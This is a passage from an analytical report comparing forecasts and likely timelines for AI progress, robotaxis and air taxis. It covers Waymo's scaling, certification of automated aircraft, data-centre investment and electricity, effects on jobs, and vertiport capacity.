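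Brooks's definition excludes a service that has replaced a driver's work with under two minutes of remote help, plus some cleaning and repair, though he is right that the industry had promised cars that needed no human help. He had softened the definition by mid-2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he counts services with remote help towards his 50-city prediction, which will still prove correct. Under the same rule, his 2032 prediction was wrong by eight years.

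### Why the errors run in opposite directions

Part of the contrast comes from who made the forecasts. Todd mostly scored forecasts by outsiders, while the missed dates for cars and aircraft came from the companies building them. People planning their own projects tend to imagine each step going well, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. People forecasting test scores are extrapolating from others' work, so they have less reason to make that mistake.

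But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the same expert panel underestimated how well AI would do on tests and was too hopeful about robotaxis. Its median forecast was that robotaxis would make 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, but their share in September 2026 was about 0.6%.

An AI test score can rise on the day a developer finishes a better model. A self-driving taxi service also needs permits, vehicles, depots and customers, and an air taxi service needs a certified aircraft design too. If a launch depends on five steps, each with an independent 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five finish on time is only about 33%. Developers can also correct a chatbot after its release, while an aircraft maker has to prove that its design is safe before selling seats.

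Forecasts were sometimes too low for real-world results as well as for tests. AI companies earned more than almost anyone expected, because they could sell their product online to customers who already had computers. Forecasts were too optimistic when they depended on other organisations changing how they worked, as with Hinton's forecast about hospitals and Altman's about AI joining the workforce.

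The heads of AI companies and air taxi companies both gain from predicting early dates, but the AI leaders' short-term forecasts were too early by months and the air taxi forecasts by years, so financial interest alone doesn't explain the size of the errors.

### Correcting a forecast for past errors

If a date keeps slipping at a steady rate s, each year that passes brings it only 1 − s years closer. A launch officially R years away will then take

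real wait = R / (1 − s)

Joby's plans imply paid US flights in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, roughly ten months from December 2026. If the date slips by 0.5 to 0.6 months for every month that passes, the wait becomes 20 to 25 months, ending between August 2028 and January 2029. This fits the estimate of 2028 for the first US type certificate. But at the past year's slip rate of one month per month, the formula gives no date, so it is only a rough check.

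Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At the car industry's average slip of 0.64, it would get there around the end of 2029. If its fleet keeps growing as fast as it did over the past year, it will get there in spring 2030. The estimates are close, but the growth rate is the better guide because it is based on Waymo's recent growth rather than three old promises.

A fixed correction is harder to justify for AI. Todd's forecasts became more accurate after late 2025, once they included the faster trend, so moving newer forecasts earlier could count that trend twice. A correction works best when the cause of the error is known, as with the growth rates in Bio Anchors.

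Todd's rule is that when company leaders say something will take six months, it will take six to 18. Applied to Demis Hassabis's forecast of two to three years for AGI, the rule gives two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035. But Todd drew the rule from short-term claims, and nobody has tested it on AGI. The panel's record on tests is a good reason to move its median of 2050 earlier, but it doesn't show by how many years. It is a much weaker reason to expect faster changes in employment, where forecasters who expected little change have so far been right.

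## Whether faster AI progress would speed up cars and aircraft

If AGI arrives earlier than the expert panel expects, robotaxis and air taxis might come sooner too. How strongly the dates are correlated also affects the chance of several large changes arriving at once. Suppose AGI by 2030 and robotaxis at scale by 2030 each have a 30% chance. The chance of both is 9% if they are independent, and 30% if neither happens without the other.

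### How better AI could help

Driving systems increasingly resemble language models. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained models that break the movements of cars, cyclists and pedestrians into small steps and predict the next step, much as a language model predicts the next token.

Waymo also uses general AI directly. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a huge collection of videos and generates interactive 3D scenes. Engineers can use plain language to request a different time of day or an invented scene. The simulator has produced a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant on the road, none of which Waymo's cars might meet in years of driving. The company expects the simulator to help it expand to new places, but Hoodline (2026) points out that such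 models add small made-up details and don't reproduce real streets exactly, so engineers still have to check the results against road data.

If driving software carries over from one city to the next, each launch should take less work. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) calls removing the driver in a new city "routine". CleanTechnica's *Waymo’s Rollout In 5 New Cities Begins Today* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the local differences it has to train for "are becoming fewer with every city". In October 2026, Waymo announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five metropolitan areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). But its German launch will still begin with mapping and supervised tests (AFP, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026).

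AI can also speed up ordinary engineering. Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Google teams working on Chrome, advertising and search used one of the company's new models to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors. Car and aircraft makers could expect some of the same benefit. Certification also involves a lot of document writing and checking, which suits language models. The gain would probably be smaller than Google's, because an aircraft maker has to prove that its code is safe before using it.

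### What better AI cannot hurry

A better AI model would not shorten the time needed to collect crash statistics, because they require real miles. If human drivers have r deaths per mile, a fleet that was no safer would have an e^(−rM) chance of driving M miles without a death. That chance falls below 5% when rM is about 3. At one death per 100 million miles, roughly the US average, a company would need 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars were safer. Waymo's fleet was driving about four million miles a week in early 2026. At that pace, 300 million miles would take 75 weeks, though a larger fleet would need less time.

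Rules also take time to change. San Diego's transit board voted in January 2026 to ask the state for local control over driverless cars, and it asked for a ban on Waymos at the airport, according to Axios' *Waymo speeds across America* (2026). California's regulator approved service in the city in August. In February, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said markets that were not yet open were among the company's biggest challenges, according to Patria.cz's *Waymo*. New York's rules, for example, did not let a driver stop paying attention, and they would have to change however good the driving system was.

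Such obstacles are the reason for Mayland's comparison of AI with a battery that charges faster than it discharges. If the battery already holds more than companies can use, charging it faster makes little difference. How well the comparison fits depends on how much of the remaining wait is work that AI can do. If that share is s, and AI does the work k times as fast, then

new wait = old wait × (1 − s + s/k)

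If AI can do half of the work ten times as fast, the wait falls by 45%. Even if AI did that half instantly, the wait would fall by only 50%. This calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another. If they overlap, only speeding up the slowest step shortens the wait.

Under Joby's plans for its US certificate, for example, seven months of preparation followed by a year of FAA test flights would end in July 2028. If AI halved the preparation time, Joby would get its certificate only three and a half months earlier. Even that is optimistic, because the preparation includes Joby's own flight tests and pilot training.

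### Rates of progress in driving and other fields

In July 2025, METR compared time horizons across several fields, including driving. Horizons for software, mathematics and scientific questions were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's driver assistance took about 20 months to double.

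METR used a different method for cars. It took the average distance between disengagements, when the human takes over from the system, and converted it to time by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. If failures occur at a constant rate and are k minutes apart on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This equals one half when t is k × ln 2, so the 50% time horizon is about 69% of the average time between failures.

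A 20-month doubling time means about 1.5-fold growth a year, compared with eightfold for a four-month doubling time. The difference matters a lot for driving, where failures have to be extremely rare. Making them a thousand times rarer takes ten doublings, or almost 17 years at Tesla's 20-month rate and just over three years at the four-month rate.

The Tesla data came from users, who may turn the system on only where they trust it. METR also thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but had no suitable data from the company. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo calls the idea that driver assistance can evolve into full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo has an interest in making that argument, but if it is right, Tesla's trend is a poor guide to when cars can drive alone. METR's comparison is still good evidence that AI can improve rapidly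 at programming without improving as rapidly at driving.

### Scaling up driving models

The effect of computing power is better evidence of a link. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 driving models of different sizes, using a dataset of 447,000 hours of human driving. Prediction errors fell steadily with more computation. Failures also became less common when the models drove a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than a human driver had. The cheaper computing that helps language models should therefore help driving models too.

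But the errors seemed to be approaching a floor. The researchers fitted the curve

L = aC^b + L∞

where L is the prediction error, C is the computation used in training, b is negative, and L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited computation. They could not tell whether the floor came from the real unpredictability of traffic or from limits of the study, such as the size of its dataset.

Driving models also need more data relative to their size. For a given amount of computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and the researchers suspect that driving models need more examples to learn rare situations. The ideal number of examples grew roughly as computation to the power of 0.44, so 100 times the computation calls for about 7.6 times as many examples. Language models could learn from text already on the internet, but a driving company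 has to collect most of its data on the road, unless simulation or recordings of other people's driving can substitute.

In other studies, models also improved with scale. *GAIA-1* (2023), which describes a model that generates driving video, predicted the full model's performance from much smaller versions. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites research in which each tenfold increase in data brought roughly the same gain. But in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), models that learned by copying human drivers approached a plateau at about 20,000 scenes. A better average score in simulation may also hide rare failures, like the ones that took Waymo off the freeways.

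### Robotaxis during the AI acceleration of 2026

In 2026, robotaxi growth slowed while AI progress sped up. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, while the time Waymo's rides took to double rose from 11 months to about 23.

Alphabet's accounts show a similar contrast. In the third quarter, its cloud computing revenue more than doubled from a year earlier because of demand for AI. Revenue in the division that includes Waymo rose 8%, from $343 million to $372 million, according to Infobae. That division also sells internet access, so Waymo's revenue may have grown faster.

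This is only weak evidence that the timelines are independent. It covers one company over a few months, and advances in general AI may take years to reach cars. Waymo's summer slowdown also seems largely due to software that mishandled closed freeway lanes, and better AI might have prevented that.

### Flying without a pilot

Most Western air taxi makers are starting with a pilot aboard, so their first aircraft do not depend on advances in AI. Pilot training, air traffic control and legal responsibility are all based on having a pilot in charge, so keeping one gives the maker less to prove.

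Removing the pilot would save about 40% per seat mile, not counting the cost of supervision from the ground. The table adapts the Berkeley study's cost of 127.9 cents per seat mile, on the assumption that a remote pilot costs as much as one aboard and that the aircraft's other costs stay the same.

| Arrangement | Passenger seats | Cost per seat mile | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot aboard | 4 | 127.9 cents | – |
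| One remote pilot per aircraft | 5 | 102.3 cents | 20% |
| One remote pilot for three aircraft | 5 | 84.2 cents | 34% |
| No remote pilot | 5 | 75.1 cents | 41% |

The automated flights of 2026 were all closer to the second row than the fourth. Joby's Cessna crossed the United States in stages, covering 3,199 miles. It taxied, took off, avoided storms and landed without input from the safety pilot aboard, according to AVweb's *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*. A pilot on the ground remained in charge and spoke to air traffic controllers (Case, *‘First’ trans-USA autonomous flight*). FAA rules required the safety pilot, and Joby used an existing airplane to avoid certification delays (Szondy, 2026, *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed*).

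Reliable Robotics flew another automated Cessna at Albuquerque in October, with a safety pilot aboard and a second pilot supervising from California. Elroy Air's cargo aircraft flew in Louisiana in August with nobody aboard, but AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026) describes it as remotely piloted. Elroy's is the only one of the three aircraft that takes off vertically, and it is not designed for passengers.

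These flights show that automation can handle a routine trip, including some bad weather, but not that one person can safely supervise several aircraft, which is where much of the saving would come from. On Reliable's aircraft, the remote pilot is responsible for safety and has to respond to air traffic control (Oxford, 2026, *Reliable Robotics Pursues FAA Certification for Network-Agnostic UAS Datalink System*). The company therefore also needs approval for its data link, which uses two satellite networks and ground stations near busy airports.

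### Why learned software is hard to certify

Joby's system has flown about 800 automated hours. If it had no serious failure in that time, the same arithmetic as for road deaths shows only that such failures probably happen less than once every 270 hours. Europe's limit for air taxis is about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody can fly enough hours to test for that, so engineers have to show that the aircraft is safe from its design.

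Engineers can trace each piece of conventional software to a written requirement and test it. The behaviour of a large learned model depends on millions of numbers that no engineer wrote, and it is very hard to prove what the model will do in a new situation. Retraining can change its behaviour throughout, so the maker may have to repeat much of the proof. A more capable model could fly better without being easier to certify.

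Makers can reduce the problem by using simpler software for the most critical jobs. Reliable Robotics based its collision avoidance on an algorithm that the FAA developed. It still had to make test flights, which confirmed that the algorithm behaves differently near airports. The company said the data from these flights was "nearly impossible to generate in a lab environment".

Reliable Robotics expects its first approval in 18 to 24 months, and that approval will still require a pilot aboard, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation* (2026). Reliable's chief executive says flights without a pilot are at least three years away, which means late 2029 at the earliest. Better AI is therefore more likely to affect how soon a thousand air taxis are flying than when the first one gets a US certificate.

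### If AI does most of the research

Lifland and colleagues think there is about an even chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Such AI could write driving software, design tests, prepare certification documents and help regulators review them. METR's comparison lends some support to the idea that physical tasks would follow. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, and suggested that within five years AI might go from replacing people for seconds or minutes to replacing them for days or weeks.

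The opposing view is that physical and legal steps would then account for nearly all of the wait. *Where's my ten minute AGI* argues that AI can master long software projects while people still do much shorter real-world jobs, because time horizons differ so much between tasks. FAA pilots would still have to fly Joby's aircraft. If AI made it easy to design new aircraft, regulators might face a longer queue.

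Faster AI progress seems unlikely to bring the first US air taxi certificate much sooner, because so much of the remaining work is flight testing. Robotaxis could benefit more, since software faults have held them back. But a 20% share of the US market would require 19 million rides a week, or about 113,000 cars each providing 24 rides a day. Waymo has about 4,500 cars. AI might increase the number of rides per car, but companies would still have to build tens of thousands of cars.

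Tesla could be an exception. If the cars it has already sold have good enough sensors and computers, which Tesla has yet to show, a breakthrough in AI could turn them into a large robotaxi fleet almost at once, and permits would become the main limit.

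## Jobs, electricity, roads and landing sites that depend on the dates

Power companies, city governments and workers often have to commit to plans years before anyone knows which predicted dates are right. A new power line can take eight years to build, and a student who starts training as an accountant in 2026 may expect to work into the 2060s. If a date turns out to be wrong, their losses depend on how much they have already spent and whether they can use the result for something else.

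### Spending on data centres

US investment in data centres and their equipment is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). This is already more than the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. In a discussion with Krugman and Furman (Krugman, 2026, *bubbel trubbel*), the economist Jared Bernstein puts the AI industry's capital spending since 2024 at more than $1 trillion and its plans through 2030 at about $6 trillion. The industry's revenue is a little under $300 billion a year, and Bernstein estimates that it would have to reach $2–3 trillion to justify the plans.

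Revenue would therefore have to grow seven- to tenfold. If it doubled every year, that would take about three years. If it grew 50% a year, it would take roughly five or six, which is also how long the chips last. Computer equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, so around $4.5 trillion of the planned $6 trillion would go on hardware that wears out within six years. If demand came five years late, companies would have to buy most of that equipment twice. They could still use the first set to serve existing customers, but probably at low prices.

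Building too little is also risky. If a company expected powerful AI in 2032 and it arrived in 2027, the company would be short of computers and could not catch up quickly, because chip packaging and memory are already scarce.

Bernstein thinks the boom is probably a bubble, but Furman is less sure. Customers can easily switch between AI companies, which should keep profits down, but even a small chance that one company comes to dominate the economy could justify its share price.

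### The effect on US output

This spending has raised US GDP by less than the amount spent. Furman used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, to simulate what would have happened if data-centre investment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, investment exceeded that trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra investment goes to imports, which add nothing to US output. The remaining quarter is worth about 0.3% of GDP, and the full model produces the same estimate.

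Rising share prices have added to the effect by making shareholders richer and more willing to spend. Together, the building and stock market booms have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. These figures exclude any gain in productivity.

The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) describes much larger estimates, in which AI investment accounted for 39% or 92% of US growth in 2025. Economists at Goldman Sachs replied that the investment had made "basically zero" difference. Most of the disagreement is about how to count imported equipment, and Furman's method is better than adding up what companies spend.

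If the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth in Furman's model would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That would not be a recession. But the model treats a bust as a boom in reverse, and Bernstein worries that hidden borrowing could make an actual bust worse. Furman also fears that companies would use a recession to replace staff with AI and never rehire them, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. Disappointing AI revenue could then lead to job losses, because existing AI would be good enough to replace some workers.

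### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the agency projected 950 TWh for 2030. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the agency's later World Energy Outlook raised this to 1,000 TWh, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase.

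The projection is fairly cautious. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks*. Five more years of growth at that rate would take their annual use to about 1,060 TWh. Each AI task uses less electricity as chips and software improve, but people are giving AI more tasks, and agents that work for hours use more electricity than a short chat.

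Companies can build data centres faster than utilities can connect them to the grid. The times below come from the IEA and from Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*.

| Item | Time needed |
| --- | --- |
| Data centre | 2–3 years |
| Power transformer | 2–4 years, up to 5 for the largest (formerly 6–12 months) |
| Gas turbine | Several years |
| Transmission line in a rich country | 4–8 years |
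| Full grid expansion plan | 10–15 years |

A data centre started in December 2026 could be ready in 2029, but if it needs a new power line, it might not get one until the end of 2034. A five-year wait would use up most of the life of any chips already installed. Companies are therefore putting gas turbines beside their data centres. Panorama reports that gas should supply about 60% of US data centres' electricity by the end of the decade, and that the IEA expects data centres' carbon emissions worldwide to rise by 70% by 2030.

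The opposite mistake is to build lines and power stations for data centres that never open. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply, and the IEA expects that some will never be built. If a utility has already spread the cost of new lines across all its customers, households will pay for them. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that the IEA has found no consistent link so far between data centres and higher electricity prices. Other customers can even benefit where the grid has spare capacity and the data centre pays its own costs.

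The world as a whole could easily absorb a five-year error. The expected increase of 515 TWh is about 1.5% of world electricity demand in 2030, or half a year's growth at the recent rate of 3%. Other customers could use that power, but they may be in a different place. A surplus in Northern Virginia would be of little use to a factory in Ohio unless someone built a transmission line between them.

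### Growth and jobs under slow and fast AI progress

Some evidence suggests that AI already affects hiring. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar fall but no link to whether the employer had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

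Karger and colleagues ran their own survey from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public, who took eight hours on average to complete it. Only about 3% of the experts invited finished the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers.

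The survey used three scenarios for AI in 2030, similar to the expert panel's. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The table gives the economists' average probabilities and median forecasts. The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

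| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | – |
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Participation rate, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Participation rate, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |

Even the rapid scenario gives growth that the United States has seen before. Economists explained that firms take a long time to reorganise, as they did with electricity, and that an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of chips and power would hold growth back. AI specialists were more optimistic about the rapid scenario, with a median forecast of 5.3% growth in the late 2040s. The economists were very uncertain about growth in that scenario. Their typical range for the same years, meant to have an 80% chance of containing the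 actual figure, ran from 1% to 7%.

Karger and colleagues calculate that rapid progress would lead to the loss of about 10 million jobs by 2050. The labor force participation rate is 4.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, and 4.2% of 270 million adults is about 11 million, which they round down. "Jobs lost" is a loose description of this number, since it includes people who retire because AI has made them rich enough and leaves out people who lose a job and keep looking for another.

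In the rapid scenario, economists expect office and professional jobs to make up about a fifth of the labour force in 2050, much as now. They expect skilled trades and industrial jobs to fall from 13% to 8%, and care and service jobs to rise from 46% to 57%. If they are right, leaving office work for a trade to escape AI would be a mistake, but they may be underestimating how much harder robots are to build than software.

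Misjudging how fast AI will advance would matter for public budgets. An economy that grows 3.3% a year instead of 2.0% is about 6.5% larger after five years, a difference of roughly $2 trillion a year for the United States. Even a correct date for AGI would leave the economic forecast uncertain. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long run came mainly from what they thought very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from how soon they expected it to arrive.

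This is a good argument for policies that help under either scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that 72% of economists support a retraining programme for workers in jobs at high risk of automation. If progress is rapid, they expect the programme to keep an extra 1% of adults, or about 2.8 million people, in the labour force. If progress is slow, the government will have trained some people unnecessarily. Yet the economists see only a 10% chance that the government will adopt the programme.

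### Drivers

About 2.2 million Americans drive heavy trucks for a living. Ride-hailing drivers are harder to count because many work part time and for more than one app, so their jobs are easier to estimate from the number of trips, which is 13.6 million a day nationwide. If a driver completes two trips an hour, an eight-hour shift covers 16. At 20% of the market, robotaxis would replace about 170,000 shifts a day, or some 240,000 full-time jobs. Fewer drivers would lose work if lower fares led people to take more trips.

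Driverless trucks would probably affect fewer people at first. The economists Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco estimated that automation threatened 300,000 to 400,000 truck-driving jobs, mostly on long routes, because drivers on shorter routes also load, unload and deal with customers. Goldman Sachs forecasts 24,000 driverless trucks in 2030. If each runs twice as many hours as the law allows a human driver, they would do the work of about 50,000 people, or 2% of heavy truck drivers. Companies could manage a change of that size by hiring fewer drivers.

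A wrong forecast costs a driver much more if the driver has borrowed money. New York taxi medallions, the permits to operate a yellow cab, sold for more than $1 million around 2014. Competition from Uber and Lyft then cut their price to less than $200,000 within about four years, and many drivers still owed most of what they had borrowed. A ride-hailing driver who buys a car on a six-year loan takes a similar but much smaller risk. Drivers can also lose money by leaving too early. One who quit in 2017 because carmakers promised robotaxis by 2022 gave up years of fares that he could still have earned.

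### Roads, parking and insurance

Researchers have long disagreed about whether driverless cars would add to traffic. In 2014, Daniel Fagnant and Kara Kockelman simulated shared driverless cars in an imaginary city. Each shared car replaced about 11 private cars, and driving empty between passengers added only about 10% to the distance travelled.

Waymo's record in California is much worse. In the third quarter of 2026, its cars drove 0.92 empty miles for every mile with a rider, so a passenger who switched from driving a private car would almost double the traffic from the trip. A passenger who switched from Uber would add about 15%, if human drivers cover 40% of their miles empty. Hubbard found that the miles Waymo's cars drove with no ride assigned rose by 50% in a single quarter. In the simulation, customers were close enough together that a car rarely had to go far for the next one.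 Waymo may get closer to that as it grows, but a city should not assume so in its plans.

Private driverless cars could add more traffic than robotaxis. Mustapha Harb and colleagues simulated owning a driverless car by giving 13 people in the San Francisco area a free chauffeur for a week. The distance their cars travelled rose by 83%, partly because people sent the chauffeur on errands without them. The result suggests that people travel more when they don't have to drive, although the sample was tiny and a free week may encourage unusual trips.

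National traffic would still change very little if robotaxis reached 20% of ride-hailing trips. At Waymo's current trip lengths, they would drive about 8 billion miles a year, or 0.25% of all US driving. The effect would be concentrated in the centres of a few cities, which could charge for empty miles. Such charges take time to introduce. New York State approved Manhattan's congestion charge in 2019, and drivers first paid it in January 2025. A city would therefore lose little by passing a law too early, but could have several years of congestion if it waited for the traffic to appear.

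A developer who leaves out parking in 2027 because of robotaxis is probably decades too early. If each of the 113,000 robotaxis needed for that 20% share replaced 11 private cars, as in the 2014 simulation, they would replace 1.2 million private cars out of more than 280 million. But a multi-storey car park can stand for 50 years, so it may be worth paying for level floors and higher ceilings, which make it easier to turn into flats or offices later.

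Robotaxis also need depots for charging and cleaning. A car that drives 200 miles a day uses about 80 kilowatt-hours, so a depot that charges 200 cars over eight hours needs about 2 megawatts. All 113,000 cars would use roughly 3.3 TWh a year, less than 1% of the expected increase from data centres. If robotaxis are late, the depot can charge delivery vans or buses.

Insurers can adjust their prices quickly because most car policies last a year or less. Liability law changes more slowly. After a crash with no human driver, the victim may have to claim against the taxi company or the maker of the driving system, and proving what the software did wrong can be hard. Britain passed a law in 2018 under which the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. It passed a fuller law in 2024, which the government planned to put into effect in the second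 half of 2027. California's police had no way to ticket a driverless car for a traffic offence until a new law took effect in July 2026, almost three years after Waymo started selling driverless rides there.

### Landing sites for air taxis

The United States has almost no vertiports, which are landing sites with charging and passenger facilities for air taxis. Hilotin notes that air taxis can also use existing helipads. Those helipads would be enough for a first service, but not for a large one.

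The FAA's 2022 design guidance for vertiports sets out three squares, one inside another: a touchdown area as wide as the aircraft, a take-off and approach area twice as wide as the aircraft, and a safety area three times as wide. For an aircraft 15 metres across, the outer square covers about 2,000 square metres, not counting parking stands. The approach path must also be clear. It rises one metre for every eight metres of distance, so a 30-metre building under it must be at least 240 metres from the take-off and approach area.

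A landing site needs a strong grid connection for charging. A stand that charges a 122.5 kWh battery at 4C draws about 490 kilowatts, and four such stands draw about as much as the 200-car robotaxi depot. Lithium batteries can reignite after firefighters put out the fire, so a site also needs plenty of water and somewhere to isolate a damaged aircraft, which is harder to provide on a roof. Noise limits the number of flights even if each one is quiet, because ten times as many flights raise the average noise level by 10 decibels.

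The number of flights a site can handle depends on its pads and its parking stands:

flights per hour = the smaller of 60P/m and 60S/t

P is the number of pads, m is the minutes each flight occupies a pad, S is the number of stands, and t is the minutes an aircraft spends on a stand. If landing and take-off occupy the pad for two minutes each, m is 4. Two of the designs from Imperial College need 10 and 19 minutes on the ground. Adding five minutes for passengers to get off and on makes t 15 or 24.

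| Site | Minutes on the stand | Flights an hour | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One helipad, with charging on the pad | – | 2 | The pad, occupied for 28 minutes per flight |
| One pad, four stands | 24 | 10 | Stands |
| One pad, four stands | 15 | 15 | Pad |
| Two pads, four stands | 15 | 16 | Stands |
| Two pads, eight stands | 15 | 30 | Pads |

A second pad adds almost no capacity without more stands. If four-seat aircraft fly two-thirds full, ten arrivals and ten departures an hour bring in about 27 passengers and carry away another 27. A single motorway lane can carry around 2,000 cars an hour. The passenger figures are upper limits, since aircraft don't arrive at even intervals and bad weather stops flights.

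A thousand air taxis, the threshold for deployment at scale, would make 30,000 flights a day if they flew as often as those in the Berkeley study. If each vertiport handled ten flights an hour for 16 hours a day, they would need about 190 vertiports. Cities would have to approve and build most of these before the aircraft could be fully used.

Dubai has gone further than most cities, with both sites for its first route certified. The one at the international airport is planned to handle 42,000 landings and 170,000 passengers a year, or about 115 landings a day with four passengers each, so the planners seem to have assumed that every seat would be full. The airport itself handles more than 90 million passengers a year.

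Archer agreed in November 2025 to pay $126 million for control of Hawthorne Airport, close to Los Angeles's main airport. Archer wants to fly its air taxis during the 2028 Olympics, although Hilotin thinks even that date does not look promising. Hawthorne is a fairly safe purchase because ordinary airplanes can keep using it if air taxis are late. A new rooftop vertiport would be riskier because helicopters might be too heavy or too noisy to use it instead.

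### How the commitments compare

The amounts at stake are very different, and so are the alternative uses.

| | Money | Life of the main equipment | Other uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | Over $1 trillion spent since 2024 | Chips: 5–6 years | Chips can run today's AI services; power lines can supply anyone nearby |
| Robotaxis | $21 billion raised or borrowed by Waymo in 2026 | Cars: about 5.5 years at 200 miles a day | Depots can charge other vehicles |
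| Air taxis | $3.6 billion in cash at Joby and Archer | Landing sites: decades | Airfields and some helipads can serve other aircraft |

Joby's and Archer's combined cash would cover less than two days of US data-centre investment, and Waymo's new funding would cover about nine days. Robotaxi companies can add cars and depots one city at a time, and stop if customers don't come. AI companies have less freedom because they have to order chips and power years ahead.

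If air taxis were five years late, Joby and Archer would run out of cash unless investors gave them more, but few people outside the industry would lose much. A five-year delay in AI revenue would affect a large proportion of Americans with retirement savings in shares. Furman calculates that seven companies at the centre of the AI boom account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch.
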